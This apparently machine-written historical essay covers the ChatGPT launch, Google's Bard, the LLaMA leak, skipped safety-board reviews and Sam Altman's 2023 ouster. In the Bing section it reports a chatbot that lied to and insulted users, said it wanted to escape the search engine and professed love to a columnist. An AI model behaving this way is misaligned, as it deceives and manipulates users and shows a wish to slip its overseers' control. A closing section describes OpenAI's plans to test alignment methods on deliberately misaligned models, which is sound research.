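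The wish for feedback explains well why OpenAI released an old model, and why it did so before GPT-4, since lessons from the public are only useful if they arrive in time. It does not explain why the team had to work through Thanksgiving, but fear of a rival does. Roose's column reported that fear only two months after the launch, when nobody yet had much reason to change the story. However, the sources are all anonymous, and some of Roose's three may be among Reuters's four. OpenAI's silence on the rumour is weak evidence against this account, because the company had an obvious motive to talk about learning from users and leave out a panic over a false rumour.

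Kahn raised the more cynical possibility that OpenAI timed the launch to help it raise money, which it was doing at the time, since a popular new product would help. The company said the timing was coincidental. The staff's forecasts support that account, because people who expected a few tens of thousands of users were not expecting to impress investors.

Accounts also differ on who made the decision. Reuters, which did not get a response from Schulman, reported that Altman gave the order. Fedus and Kim said that Schulman had the deciding vote and made the final call on the date. Most likely Altman wanted a chatbot out quickly, and Schulman, who had one, decided which chatbot to release and when. Either way, only a handful of people made the decision, within days.

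### The choices inside the launch

OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview" in its post, and staff called it a "low-key research preview". Fedus told Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that the team did not want to oversell it as a big advance. Altman tweeted that day that it was an early demo with a lot of limitations. That label gave the company an excuse when the site crashed, since nobody had promised a reliable service. The label also affected how staff thought about risk. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the model's known faults "felt fine" for a research preview, because the team had first intended ChatGPT to be one.

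OpenAI chose the name even more quickly. Turley recalls that the product was going to be called "Chat with GPT-3.5" until roughly the night before the launch, when somebody realised how awkward that was to say. He has since wished they had gone further and called it "Chat". OpenAI bought the address chat.com in mid-2023 for more than $10 million in cash and stock. The one practical advantage of "ChatGPT" over the original name was that it did not tie the product to a model OpenAI was about to replace. The change probably made little difference to how many people signed up in the first week.

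Free access probably mattered much more. Altman put the computing cost at "single-digit cents" per conversation. By early February 2023, the site had about five million visits a day, according to Roose's sources. If each visit meant one conversation, computing cost between $350,000 and $3.2 million a week. OpenAI had projected just under $30 million in revenue and a loss of $544.5 million for 2022, according to documents that Kahn obtained. A company expecting 50,000 users could give the product away without much thought, and in that sense the low forecast helped make the launch free.

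The team deliberately left some features out of ChatGPT at launch, including a history of past conversations. The staff had guessed that people would want one, and it was the first thing users asked for.

OpenAI judged whether the model was safe enough by comparing it with what was already available. Schulman told Heaven that the company's biggest worry was the model's tendency to make things up. But OpenAI had already released InstructGPT, an earlier version tuned to follow instructions, and other companies' models were also out, so ChatGPT only had to do better than those. "Limited evaluations" suggested that it was a bit more factual and a bit safer. Agarwal said ChatGPT did produce some unwanted answers, but only of a kind that GPT-3.5 also produced.

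This is a sensible way to test the model, but a poor way to judge the launch, because it compares answers one at a time and ignores how many there will be. In a hypothetical example, an old model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 and writes 100,000 answers a day gives 100 harmful answers a day. A new model that is half as likely to give a harmful answer but writes ten million answers a day gives 5,000. The older models had also reached people mostly through developers' applications, which OpenAI at first reviewed before they went live, whereas anyone could open a ChatGPT account. Agarwal said afterwards that ChatGPT's popularity had turned problems the company already knew about into critical ones.

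Accounts differ on how many people took part in the checks. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making models do what users want, told Heaven that "everybody at OpenAI" sat down and tried to break the model, and that outside groups did the same. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety functions, did not realise the launch had happened (quoted in Willison, 2023). Leike was probably speaking loosely, though people may also have tested a model without knowing when it would be released.

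The last and least formal check came on the eve of the launch, when Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions. Mark Chen, who later became head of research, recalled on OpenAI's podcast that Sutskever found perhaps five of the answers acceptable, and that the company then had a real decision to make. Nobody has published the questions, and ten were too few to learn much from. A model that could handle 30% of such questions would get exactly five right about one time in ten, and so would a model that could handle 70%. Chen explained the doubts by saying that people who work with a model every day stop noticing what is impressive about it. He also called this a "very famous story" at OpenAI, which is a reason for some caution, since stories a company tells about itself tend to become more dramatic with retelling.

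### Fifty thousand users, or a million

In a poll on OpenAI's internal Slack, most employees guessed that ChatGPT would get between 10,000 and 50,000 users. The Verge reported that someone suggested a million and colleagues called that wildly optimistic. The Atlantic described a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. These may have been two separate contests, or one of the reporters' sources may have forgotten the guess of a million. Hao writes that the engineers prepared enough server capacity for 100,000 users, to be safe.

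ChatGPT passed a million users within five days, at least 20 times what most of the staff had guessed. Users in Japan crashed the servers a few hours after launch, while the researchers in San Francisco were asleep. Turley remembers thinking on the first day that the dashboard must be broken, on the second that this was a local craze in Japan, on the third that it was going viral but would fade, and on the fourth that it would change the world. The company ran out of chips and database connections. For the winter break, the team put up an error page with a poem about the outage, which Turley thinks GPT-3 wrote. Andrew Mayne, the podcast's host and a former employee, recalled Altman telling the Christmas party that the excitement would die down.

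In January 2023 Altman said he would have expected about a tenth as much of everything. This matches the records fairly well, since a tenth of a million is 100,000. A year after the launch, Brockman wrote that the team had expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4, according to Business Insider.

The often-repeated claim that ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after launch comes from analysts at the bank UBS, who estimated monthly users in January 2023 from Similarweb's web-traffic data. Roose's two sources, who knew the company's figures, gave more than 30 million users at about the same time. Different definitions of a user might explain part of the gap, but not all of it. The UBS analysts assumed about 13 million different visitors a day, while Roose's sources counted about five million visits, and a site cannot have more daily visitors than visits. Unless traffic fell by more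 than half within weeks, at least one set of numbers is wrong. The lower set deserves more trust because it came from inside the company, and The Verge was still using it in December 2024 after interviewing the ChatGPT team.

OpenAI could have settled the question but chose not to. When Brockman tweeted in December that ChatGPT had reached two million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet, saying it was unwise to advertise such rapid growth. Two people familiar with Altman's views told Roose that Altman worried about a regulatory backlash and inflated expectations for later models. Even at 30 million users in two months, ChatGPT had grown far faster than Instagram, which took nearly a year to reach ten million.

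### Why Meta's chatbots failed and this one did not

Two recent failures at Meta made OpenAI's staff nervous. BlenderBot, a chatbot released a few months earlier, was unpopular. In November, Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific work, and withdrew it after three days because it was generating false research. Kim and Fedus remembered colleagues citing failures like these as a reason to wait for something more polished.

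Like Galactica, ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible-sounding answers that were wrong or nonsensical. OpenAI put this first in its own list of the chatbot's limitations and said it would be hard to fix. But Meta had offered Galactica as a help to scientists, for whom an invented reference is worse than none, while OpenAI offered a general chatbot and admitted the fault on the first day. In early 2023, Agarwal made a similar point about search engines. One factual error became a big issue for Google or Microsoft because people expect a search engine to be right, and they expected less of a playful chatbot. The modest label gave ChatGPT some protection from Galactica's fate by limiting people's anger at its errors, but it could not make them come back every day.

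Leike pointed out that the basic models behind ChatGPT had been available through OpenAI's API for almost a year, and Schulman said that ChatGPT did not differ much from them on standard benchmarks. OpenAI had changed the post-training. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the examples it had used for InstructGPT. The reward signal came from trainers' rankings of alternative replies, as it had for InstructGPT.

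An example in the launch post illustrates the difference between InstructGPT and ChatGPT. When asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015, InstructGPT replied that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT replied that Columbus died in 1506, but offered to imagine the visit.

Neither a free chat window on a large model nor good training was enough on its own. Meta's BlenderBot was a free chatbot, and its largest version was built on OPT-175B, a model as big as GPT-3. InstructGPT had nearly the same training as ChatGPT and was available from January 2022, but OpenAI had not pitched it to the public, and it could not hold a conversation in the same way. ChatGPT seems to have been the first product to combine a model trained to be helpful in conversation with a page where anyone could try it for free. A person who got a poor answer could say so and ask again, without knowing how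 to write a prompt.

Four products are a small sample, and luck may have played a part. Leike told Heaven in early 2023 that the team did not understand what was driving ChatGPT's popularity. The early tests are another reason for caution, since most of the 50 friends and relatives had much the same product for free and did not use it every day. One difference is that they were trying it alone, whereas after 30 November people could see what thousands of others were doing with it. Schulman remembered his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots of conversations. Each screenshot gave readers an idea of what to ask, which Brockman's beta testers had lacked.

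### The directors who found out on Twitter

OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to control the company, and in 2026 three of its former members testified about the launch in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had joined the board in 2021, said in a video deposition that she learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). She was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) gives the same account. Shivon Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT being released without any communication to the board (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,'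 distrust*). Tasha McCauley also testified about Altman's failure to inform the board of the decision, according to the news report *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

One court report, in Local News Matters (2026), linked Toner's remark about not knowing beforehand to the release of "ChatGPT-4". The reporter probably mixed up two products, since the other accounts of her testimony are about ChatGPT itself.

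None of the three was a neutral witness. Toner and McCauley voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. But they testified under oath, they agree on the main point, and a single email to the board would have been enough to contradict them. KTVU's *Live updates* recorded that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims were about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle what the directors knew about ChatGPT.

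Some directors knew about the launch, so it is also too broad to say that the board did not know. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were all on the board, and Sutskever was asking the model questions the night before. The directors who were not told came from outside the company, and their job was to oversee the people inside it.

Telling the board about the launch would probably not have changed much. The directors would have heard about a free preview, with perhaps 50,000 users, of a model no more capable than one already on sale. Zilis, despite her concern, later voted for the big 2023 contract with Microsoft. The silence suggests that management thought the launch was too small to mention to the board. But it did damage later, because directors who had learned of the company's most important product from strangers had one more reason to distrust its chief executive. Hao told Tech Policy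 Press in November 2023 that there had always been drama at OpenAI, but that ChatGPT had raised the stakes.

### What it did to OpenAI

In January 2023, less than eight weeks after the launch, Microsoft announced a new investment of as much as $10 billion. It had already invested $3 billion, including $2 billion that was secret until Fortune reported it. Under the terms Kahn saw, once OpenAI's first investors had recovered their money, Microsoft would take 75% of the profits until it had earned back its $13 billion, and then 49% until it had made $92 billion.

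Microsoft would probably have made a large investment in OpenAI even without ChatGPT. It had backed the company since 2019, OpenAI was already raising funds when ChatGPT came out, and GPT-4 was in testing. ChatGPT may have gotten OpenAI a better price or sped up the deal. It more likely influenced other investors, who rushed to buy shares that employees were selling at a reported valuation of $29 billion.

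The launch had a clearer effect on what kind of company OpenAI became. OpenAI had around 375 employees in early 2023 and roughly 2,000 by the end of 2024. After ChatGPT took off, the company forecast revenue of $1 billion for 2024. In December 2024, The Verge put the chatbot's revenue at $4 billion and its weekly users at 300 million. By 2026 OpenAI was announcing more than 900 million users and nine million paying businesses, according to DT Next's *For OpenAI’s Altman, Anthropic’s Amodei competition getting deeply personal*. Some of this growth would have come anyway, because OpenAI already had people working on an assistant. If the company would otherwise have kept to its March 2023 date, the order in November brought its first mass-market chatbot forward by about three and a half months.

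The launch also changed how OpenAI released models. Turley compared the old way to selling hardware, where a company launches rarely, has to get the product right, and doesn't expect to update it. With ChatGPT the company began shipping frequent changes, watching how users reacted and withdrawing whatever did not work. The first updates came within weeks, to deal with complaints such as overly long answers. This made errors easier to fix, and OpenAI now made many more decisions about a model's behaviour after launch, when millions of people were already using it.

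ChatGPT made a chat window the normal way for the public to use a language model. Chatbots were an old idea, and Google's engineers had wanted to release LaMDA as one well before November 2022, but ChatGPT gave other companies a success to copy. The Atlantic's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* credits the launch with establishing the format and prompting Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Turley said in 2024 that OpenAI had meant to build something much more useful but had got "pretty sidetracked" by making the chatbot great. He expected that within a year ChatGPT would no longer look like a chatbot.

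## 2023: hurried launches, a leak and missed reviews

When ChatGPT appeared, Google still had the AI principles review that had kept LaMDA from the public. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board meant to review risky releases before launch, and Microsoft says the two companies set up its procedures in 2021. Both checks remained in place in 2023, but Google's executives rushed their review, and OpenAI's directors learned that a trial of GPT-4 had gone ahead without the safety board's approval. Meta relied mainly on an application form to control access to its new model, which leaked onto the open internet within about a week.

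### Google calls its chatbot an experiment

In December 2022, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Sundar Pichai later said in a podcast interview that he had not issued one himself, though others might have used the phrase in emails. According to the newspaper's *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023), Google's whole agenda changed in nine days, and Pichai decided to get a set of AI products ready immediately.

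On a Friday shortly before Christmas, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told four of his employees that they would spend the next few days making new slides for a meeting about the safety of Google's products. They had spent weeks preparing and had finished their slides, but the agenda had changed. Walker had to persuade the Advanced Technology Review Council, the group of senior executives at the meeting, to drop its usual caution. The New York Times called this an edict, something rare at Google.

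The article also reports that the council reached a compromise. Google would limit the rollout and call the release an experiment instead of a product, so that it did not have to be perfect. A Google spokeswoman replied that the council had no power to decide how Google released products. The label resembled OpenAI's "research preview", but Google chose it knowing that a chatbot could attract millions of users, whereas OpenAI had expected perhaps 50,000. In January the same newspaper described a company presentation that included a "green lane" for faster fairness and ethics reviews and a statement that Google could "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted.

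Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Two days later, people noticed that an advertisement showed Bard making a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bard opened to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

By then, according to a former high-level employee who spoke anonymously in Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*, Google's own expert reviewers had called Bard unsafe and said the company should not turn it on. Jen Gennai, who directed the Responsible Innovation team, allegedly edited their responses and sent the product to leadership anyway. The source also said that some employees wanted to examine Bard's training data, but that executives refused because Google was losing to ChatGPT.

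Google told Fox Business that these were old claims from a single former employee and misrepresented how it launches products. The source was plainly angry, and nobody has confirmed the remark about losing to ChatGPT. The claim about the review has better support, because The New York Times had already reported in April 2023 that two reviewers recommended against releasing Bard and that Gennai changed their document. Gennai told the newspaper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks. She said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether to release it.

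Both sides agree that Gennai edited the review, but they disagree about whether the reviewers had any say over the launch. If Gennai was right about the rules, the reviewers lost that say because Google called Bard an experiment.

The review process may have been weak even before Google was in a hurry. The former employee said that submissions arrived through a Google form known as CHAOS, which had no alerts and usually no deadline, so a request could sit with someone who was away. Many reviewers had no background in AI. Product teams could refuse to run a test the reviewers asked for, because the two groups reported to different executives. After a reorganisation, according to the same source, the focus of the risk assessment changed from how a model might affect users to how it might hurt the business.

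Bard would probably still have come out that spring even if Gennai had passed on the reviewers' recommendation unchanged, because Pichai had decided on the launch in December, announced it in February and was falling further behind every week. A blunt warning might have led to a few more weeks of testing.

### GPT-4 in India, and Sydney everywhere else

Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team until 2024, testified in Musk's lawsuit that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 through its Bing search engine in a trial in India before the deployment safety board had evaluated it. She said the model was not a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent. OpenAI needed to know that people followed its safety processes reliably before the models became more powerful, she said, as *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported.

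When The New York Times first asked Microsoft about the trial in June 2024, the company denied that it had used GPT-4. It then changed its statement, saying that Bing had run a small test that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. It also said the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand. That admission is the best evidence available, since Microsoft had reason to stick to its denial. Search engines routinely test changes on small groups of users, so whoever started this test may have considered it ordinary work.

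The safety board was also fairly new to its job. Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, testified that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Robertson and Lopatto.

Microsoft opened a version of Bing with a built-in chatbot to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced Bard. Five weeks later, Microsoft confirmed the chatbot had been running on GPT-4 all along. OpenAI's staff had reportedly warned Microsoft against launching so early, saying it could take time to reduce the model's inaccurate and strange answers.

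Users soon got those answers. The chatbot insulted people, lied to them, gave sulky replies and claimed to know who its enemies were. It told one user who wanted to see the new Avatar film that the year was still 2022, and replied rudely when corrected. In a long exchange with the columnist Kevin Roose, it said that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft and OpenAI then hurried to reassure the public.

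A language model writes each reply by continuing the whole conversation so far, including any hostile or emotional messages from the user and its own earlier outbursts. Microsoft said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into answers outside its intended tone. On 17 February, Microsoft limited people to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day. A new conversation doesn't include the earlier messages, so the company could interrupt escalating exchanges without retraining the model. The limit also made the chatbot less useful. Microsoft raised it to six exchanges per conversation within days and kept loosening it over the following months.

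Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had said that researchers, policy experts and engineers thoroughly studied the chatbot's potential harms before its release. The headline of the Semafor article that quotes him, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*, casts doubt on his statement. Microsoft also said it had not fully envisioned people using Bing for long, entertaining conversations. Both statements could be true if the tests focused on short searches and dangerous requests.

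However, some users in India appear to have used Sydney months before Roose did. In November 2022, one of them complained on a Microsoft support forum that the chatbot had turned rude and had told them it was useless to report it because nobody would listen. According to the full headline of Rubino's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, no one noticed the rollout.

It is unclear whether the rude chatbot was part of the unapproved GPT-4 trial. The dates fit, but Microsoft said that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature it had been testing in India since late 2020, on earlier models, so the chatbot may have been running on one of those. Either way, Microsoft had a written complaint about the same behaviour that embarrassed it in February. A safety board that knew about the trials would have had a reason to ask for such complaints.

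The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird and launched it* found contradictions between the launch and Microsoft's published rules for responsible AI, but it also gave the best argument in the company's favour. Large models may become useful to society only if society takes part in developing them, and a launch brings forward debates about rules that would have to happen anyway. Bing's launch did some of this, with little documented harm beyond upset users and bad press. But the argument doesn't justify skipping a review, because Microsoft could have done one and still learned from the public afterwards.

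### LLaMA escapes in a week

On 24 February 2023, Meta's research division announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta's researchers trained the models on public data for longer than usual for their size, and reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests although it was less than a tenth as big. Meta published the code but gave the weights only to people who applied, mainly academics and researchers in government, civil society and industry, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Meta had released OPT-175B on similar terms the year before.

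On 3 March somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan for downloading the weights through a file-sharing system in which every downloader also passes the file on. Somebody else cheekily proposed adding the link to Meta's instructions to save the company bandwidth. Meta sent takedown requests to some sites that hosted copies. It acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process but said its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness.

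Meta could use an application form to choose who received the file, but the form couldn't stop those people from sharing it. Suppose each approved person had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it. The chance of it staying private would be about 37% with 1,000 recipients and about 5% with 3,000. Meta later said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access, so a leak was likely eventually unless it refused nearly everybody.

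Others quickly built on LLaMA. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, published llama.cpp, software that runs the models on an ordinary laptop. It can store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks the smallest LLaMA from about 14 gigabytes to 3.5 with some loss of quality. Three days later, a Stanford team released Alpaca. They had an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on them, for less than $600 in all. At the end of March, researchers from several universities announced Vicuna, a LLaMA model fine-tuned for about $300 on some 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online.

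To respect Meta's licence, the Vicuna team published only the differences between their weights and Meta's original ones. Users had to add these differences to Meta's weights to get a working model. Only people Meta had approved were supposed to have the original weights, but after the leak anyone could get them.

In early May, a memo became public in which a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over people working with open models. The engineer dated the burst of progress in open models to the LLaMA leak. The timing supports this, but not everything that followed the leak depended on it. Meta was approving researchers like those at Stanford, so Alpaca could have appeared without the leak. The leak mattered more to hobbyists like those who flocked to llama.cpp, many of whom had no institution to list on Meta's application form.

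Without the leak, the public would probably have had a similar model soon anyway. In early May, the start-up MosaicML published a 7-billion-parameter model, free for commercial use, and said it matched the LLaMA model of the same size. Later that month, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released a 40-billion-parameter model called Falcon. Judging by these releases, the leak gave the public a good open model two or three months early. Its effect on programmers' tools probably lasted longer, since they built them around LLaMA's design and kept using them for later models.

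On 18 July Meta released Llama 2, whose weights almost anyone could download and use commercially. The licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users, in practice Meta's biggest rivals, to ask for permission.

The leak may have pushed Meta towards more openness. The company had seen its restrictions fail without much harm to itself, and had seen outsiders improve its model for free. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg criticising the release of the first version as careless. Six weeks later, Meta opened up further.

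Meta also had reasons that did not depend on the leak. Zuckerberg told investors in April that Meta, unlike some competitors, was not selling access to its models as a cloud service, so it gained if the rest of the industry standardised on its tools and improved them. Meta had followed the same approach for years with PyTorch, its free software for building AI. It had also begun training Llama 2 in January, before the leak, though we can't tell from this what licence it had in mind. Most likely, the leak made it easier to argue for an open release inside a company that was already inclined to do it.

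### What Altman told Murati

OpenAI also had a new model to clear that autumn. On 6 May 2026, the court hearing Musk's lawsuit watched a video deposition by Mira Murati, the company's chief technology officer until 2024. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony under oath that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, he had been telling the truth, she answered "No".

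Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who, according to Peters, joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021 and is now its chief strategy officer. She testified that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure that the safety board reviewed the model.

The model was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster GPT-4 that OpenAI announced on 6 November 2023. The evidence is in the deposition of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, taken on 1 October 2025 and posted online as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. Sutskever's 52-page memo about Altman, written in 2023, had a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". OpenAI's own lawyer called this "the Turbo matter" and named GPT-4 Turbo when asking about the section.

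Sutskever's answers to the lawyer also showed how little he knew at first hand. All the screenshots in that section came from Murati. He had never spoken to Kwon about it and did not know whether the model went through the safety board. He admitted that he had thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed a review, but had not really known. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

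Murati spoke to both men, so her knowledge was firsthand, and there was a written record. *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* (Al-Sibai, 2025) summarises a book excerpt by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey that mentions a Slack screenshot of Altman's claim. In Hagey's account, too, the lawyer denied having said it. This is good evidence that Altman's statement was wrong. It is harder to establish whether he knew that, because he could have misunderstood Kwon or mistaken a casual remark for a decision. Murati now runs a competing company, but Hagey's version was in print a year before the trial, and Sutskever's memo dates from 2023.

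Altman took the stand six days after the court saw Murati's video. He said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had misled people he did business with, Altman said he did not think so. KTVU reported that he also said he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about what he called misunderstandings. In these answers, he did not address what he had told Murati about the legal department. Jeremy Kolter, a safety researcher, testified for the defence that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety, but he joined OpenAI's board in 2024, after these events.

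On 18 May the advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had brought his claims too late, and the judge dismissed them. The verdict therefore did not settle who was right either. Musk said he would appeal.

### Five days in November

By autumn 2023, OpenAI's outside directors had heard several such stories. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's excerpt, reports that in winter 2022 Altman told the board that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not mention Microsoft's trial in India, and the independent directors heard about it informally, according to Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman’s OpenAI ouster* (2025). They were also surprised to find that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did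 not benefit from it.

In October 2023 Toner published a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he told Altman he would support removing her. Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that Altman had misrepresented her position by telling a colleague that she wanted Toner gone.

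None of these episodes would have led to a chief executive being fired by itself. Toner testified that the board acted on a pattern of behaviour involving honesty and candour. The missed review in India also raised concerns about candour. The directors seem to have been less alarmed by the trial than by finding out about it by accident, because a part-time board can oversee a company only if its managers tell it the truth. McCauley said the directors had no confidence that what they heard was enough to make informed decisions.

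Toner said that concerns from both Murati and Sutskever had advanced the board's own. But Sutskever testified that most or all of his screenshots came from Murati, and that he had repeated what she told him about Altman's and Greg Brockman's earlier jobs without checking it. So when the two agreed, the directors were often relying on Murati's account alone.

On 16 November, four of the six directors (Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) voted to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman from the board. They named Murati interim chief executive. The next day OpenAI announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, without giving examples.

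The directors had 52 pages of examples but did not show them to the staff or to Microsoft, possibly because publishing them would have exposed Murati and Sutskever as the sources. In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field (2026) reported Toner's complaint that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team about her part in the decision. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which side would win and did not realize that her own support would decide the outcome.

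Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay, that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and that the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times. At one meeting, she and other executives said they would quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes. When the executives argued that destroying OpenAI would betray its mission, Toner replied that it could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever heard the remark and, at that point, "definitely" disagreed.

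By Monday 20 November the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too. Employees also had money at stake, because the company was arranging for them to sell some of their shares, and the sale would probably have been cancelled if the company collapsed. Altman returned five days after his dismissal.

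Sutskever has called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors' most easily avoided mistake was keeping their reasons secret, which four people chose to do over a few days. An explanation might have kept some employees neutral and made it harder for Murati to change sides, but it probably would not have kept Altman out. The directors could legally dismiss anyone they liked, but Microsoft's offer meant that the staff could leave together and still have jobs, and the company was not worth controlling without them.

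Of the four directors who had voted against Altman, only D'Angelo remained on the new board.

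## 2020 to 2025: safety staff, computing time and testing time

Most safety decisions at an AI lab are more routine than the vote OpenAI's outside directors took on Altman. Managers decide which researchers to try hardest to keep, how many chips a team gets each quarter and how many days testers have with a finished model. There is good evidence that choices like these reduced the safety work done at OpenAI between 2020 and 2025, but much weaker evidence that any of them led to a particular injury.

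### The departures that founded Anthropic

In December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years, and thanked him for helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3. The forum post *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* reproduced a statement in which Altman said he looked forward to "a collaborative relationship" with Amodei and his co-founders. Neither text contains any hint of a quarrel. In 2021 Amodei founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI colleagues, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

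Amodei has since given less friendly explanations. Fortune (2023) reported that he quit because he wanted to build a more trusted model. In a later interview he said he had disagreed with people at OpenAI about safety, but would not have left over that alone, since people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He put more weight on trust, and on feeling that someone was not honest and did not hold the values they claimed.

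Both accounts are from interested parties. OpenAI had good reason to be polite about losing its head of research, and Amodei was running a rival company when he gave his account. His complaint resembles what Murati, Toner and McCauley later said about Altman under oath. Their testimony gives his complaint some support, although it was mostly about events after Amodei had left.

The leaders who left OpenAI are usually seen as the ones who cared most about safety, but they had also built its most powerful models. In *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao describes Amodei pressing to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should build larger models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that it could use its lead to make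 them safe. When he left, OpenAI therefore lost a senior advocate of both fast development and slow releases.

Anthropic was a new lab that put safety research at the centre of its plans and, in 2022, kept its first chatbot off the market for months. It was also another competitor, and by September 2023 it had raised billions of dollars from Google, Salesforce and Amazon, as Fortune noted.

If Reuters and Hao are right that a rumour about Anthropic's chatbot made Altman hurry in November 2022, then ChatGPT came out when it did partly because staff had left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Those founders had wanted to release models slowly, but they would have unintentionally helped bring forward the fastest-growing launch the industry had seen. Some critics argue that the founders sped up the whole field, first by building GPT-3 and then by competing with OpenAI. The claim about GPT-3 is more convincing,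 because Hao found that the model led DeepMind, a Google-owned lab, to put more resources into language models. Google and Microsoft were already racing by the time Claude went on sale, so one more competitor probably changed the pace less.

Anthropic also allowed unhappy safety researchers at OpenAI to leave after losing an argument and still work on frontier models. This was good for the research, but it meant OpenAI could more easily lose the people most likely to object to a launch. The departures can't be linked to any specific harm to the public. Whether they made the world safer depends largely on how Anthropic handles models much more capable than any that existed in 2021.

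### The 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work on controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would lead the team, which had four years to solve the main technical problems. The company was concerned because post-training relies on people rating a model's answers, and people cannot reliably rate the work of something much smarter than themselves.

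The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. Before trusting it, the researchers would have to train it with other AI models helping to judge its work, and search for bad behaviour and for worrying patterns inside the model. They would also have to train some misaligned models deliberately to see whether their tests caught them. All this would need a lot of chips, so the company promised 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) quotes Leike's tweet that this was "not a small amount". The company's announcement also advertised jobs, and some researchers may have joined because of the promise.

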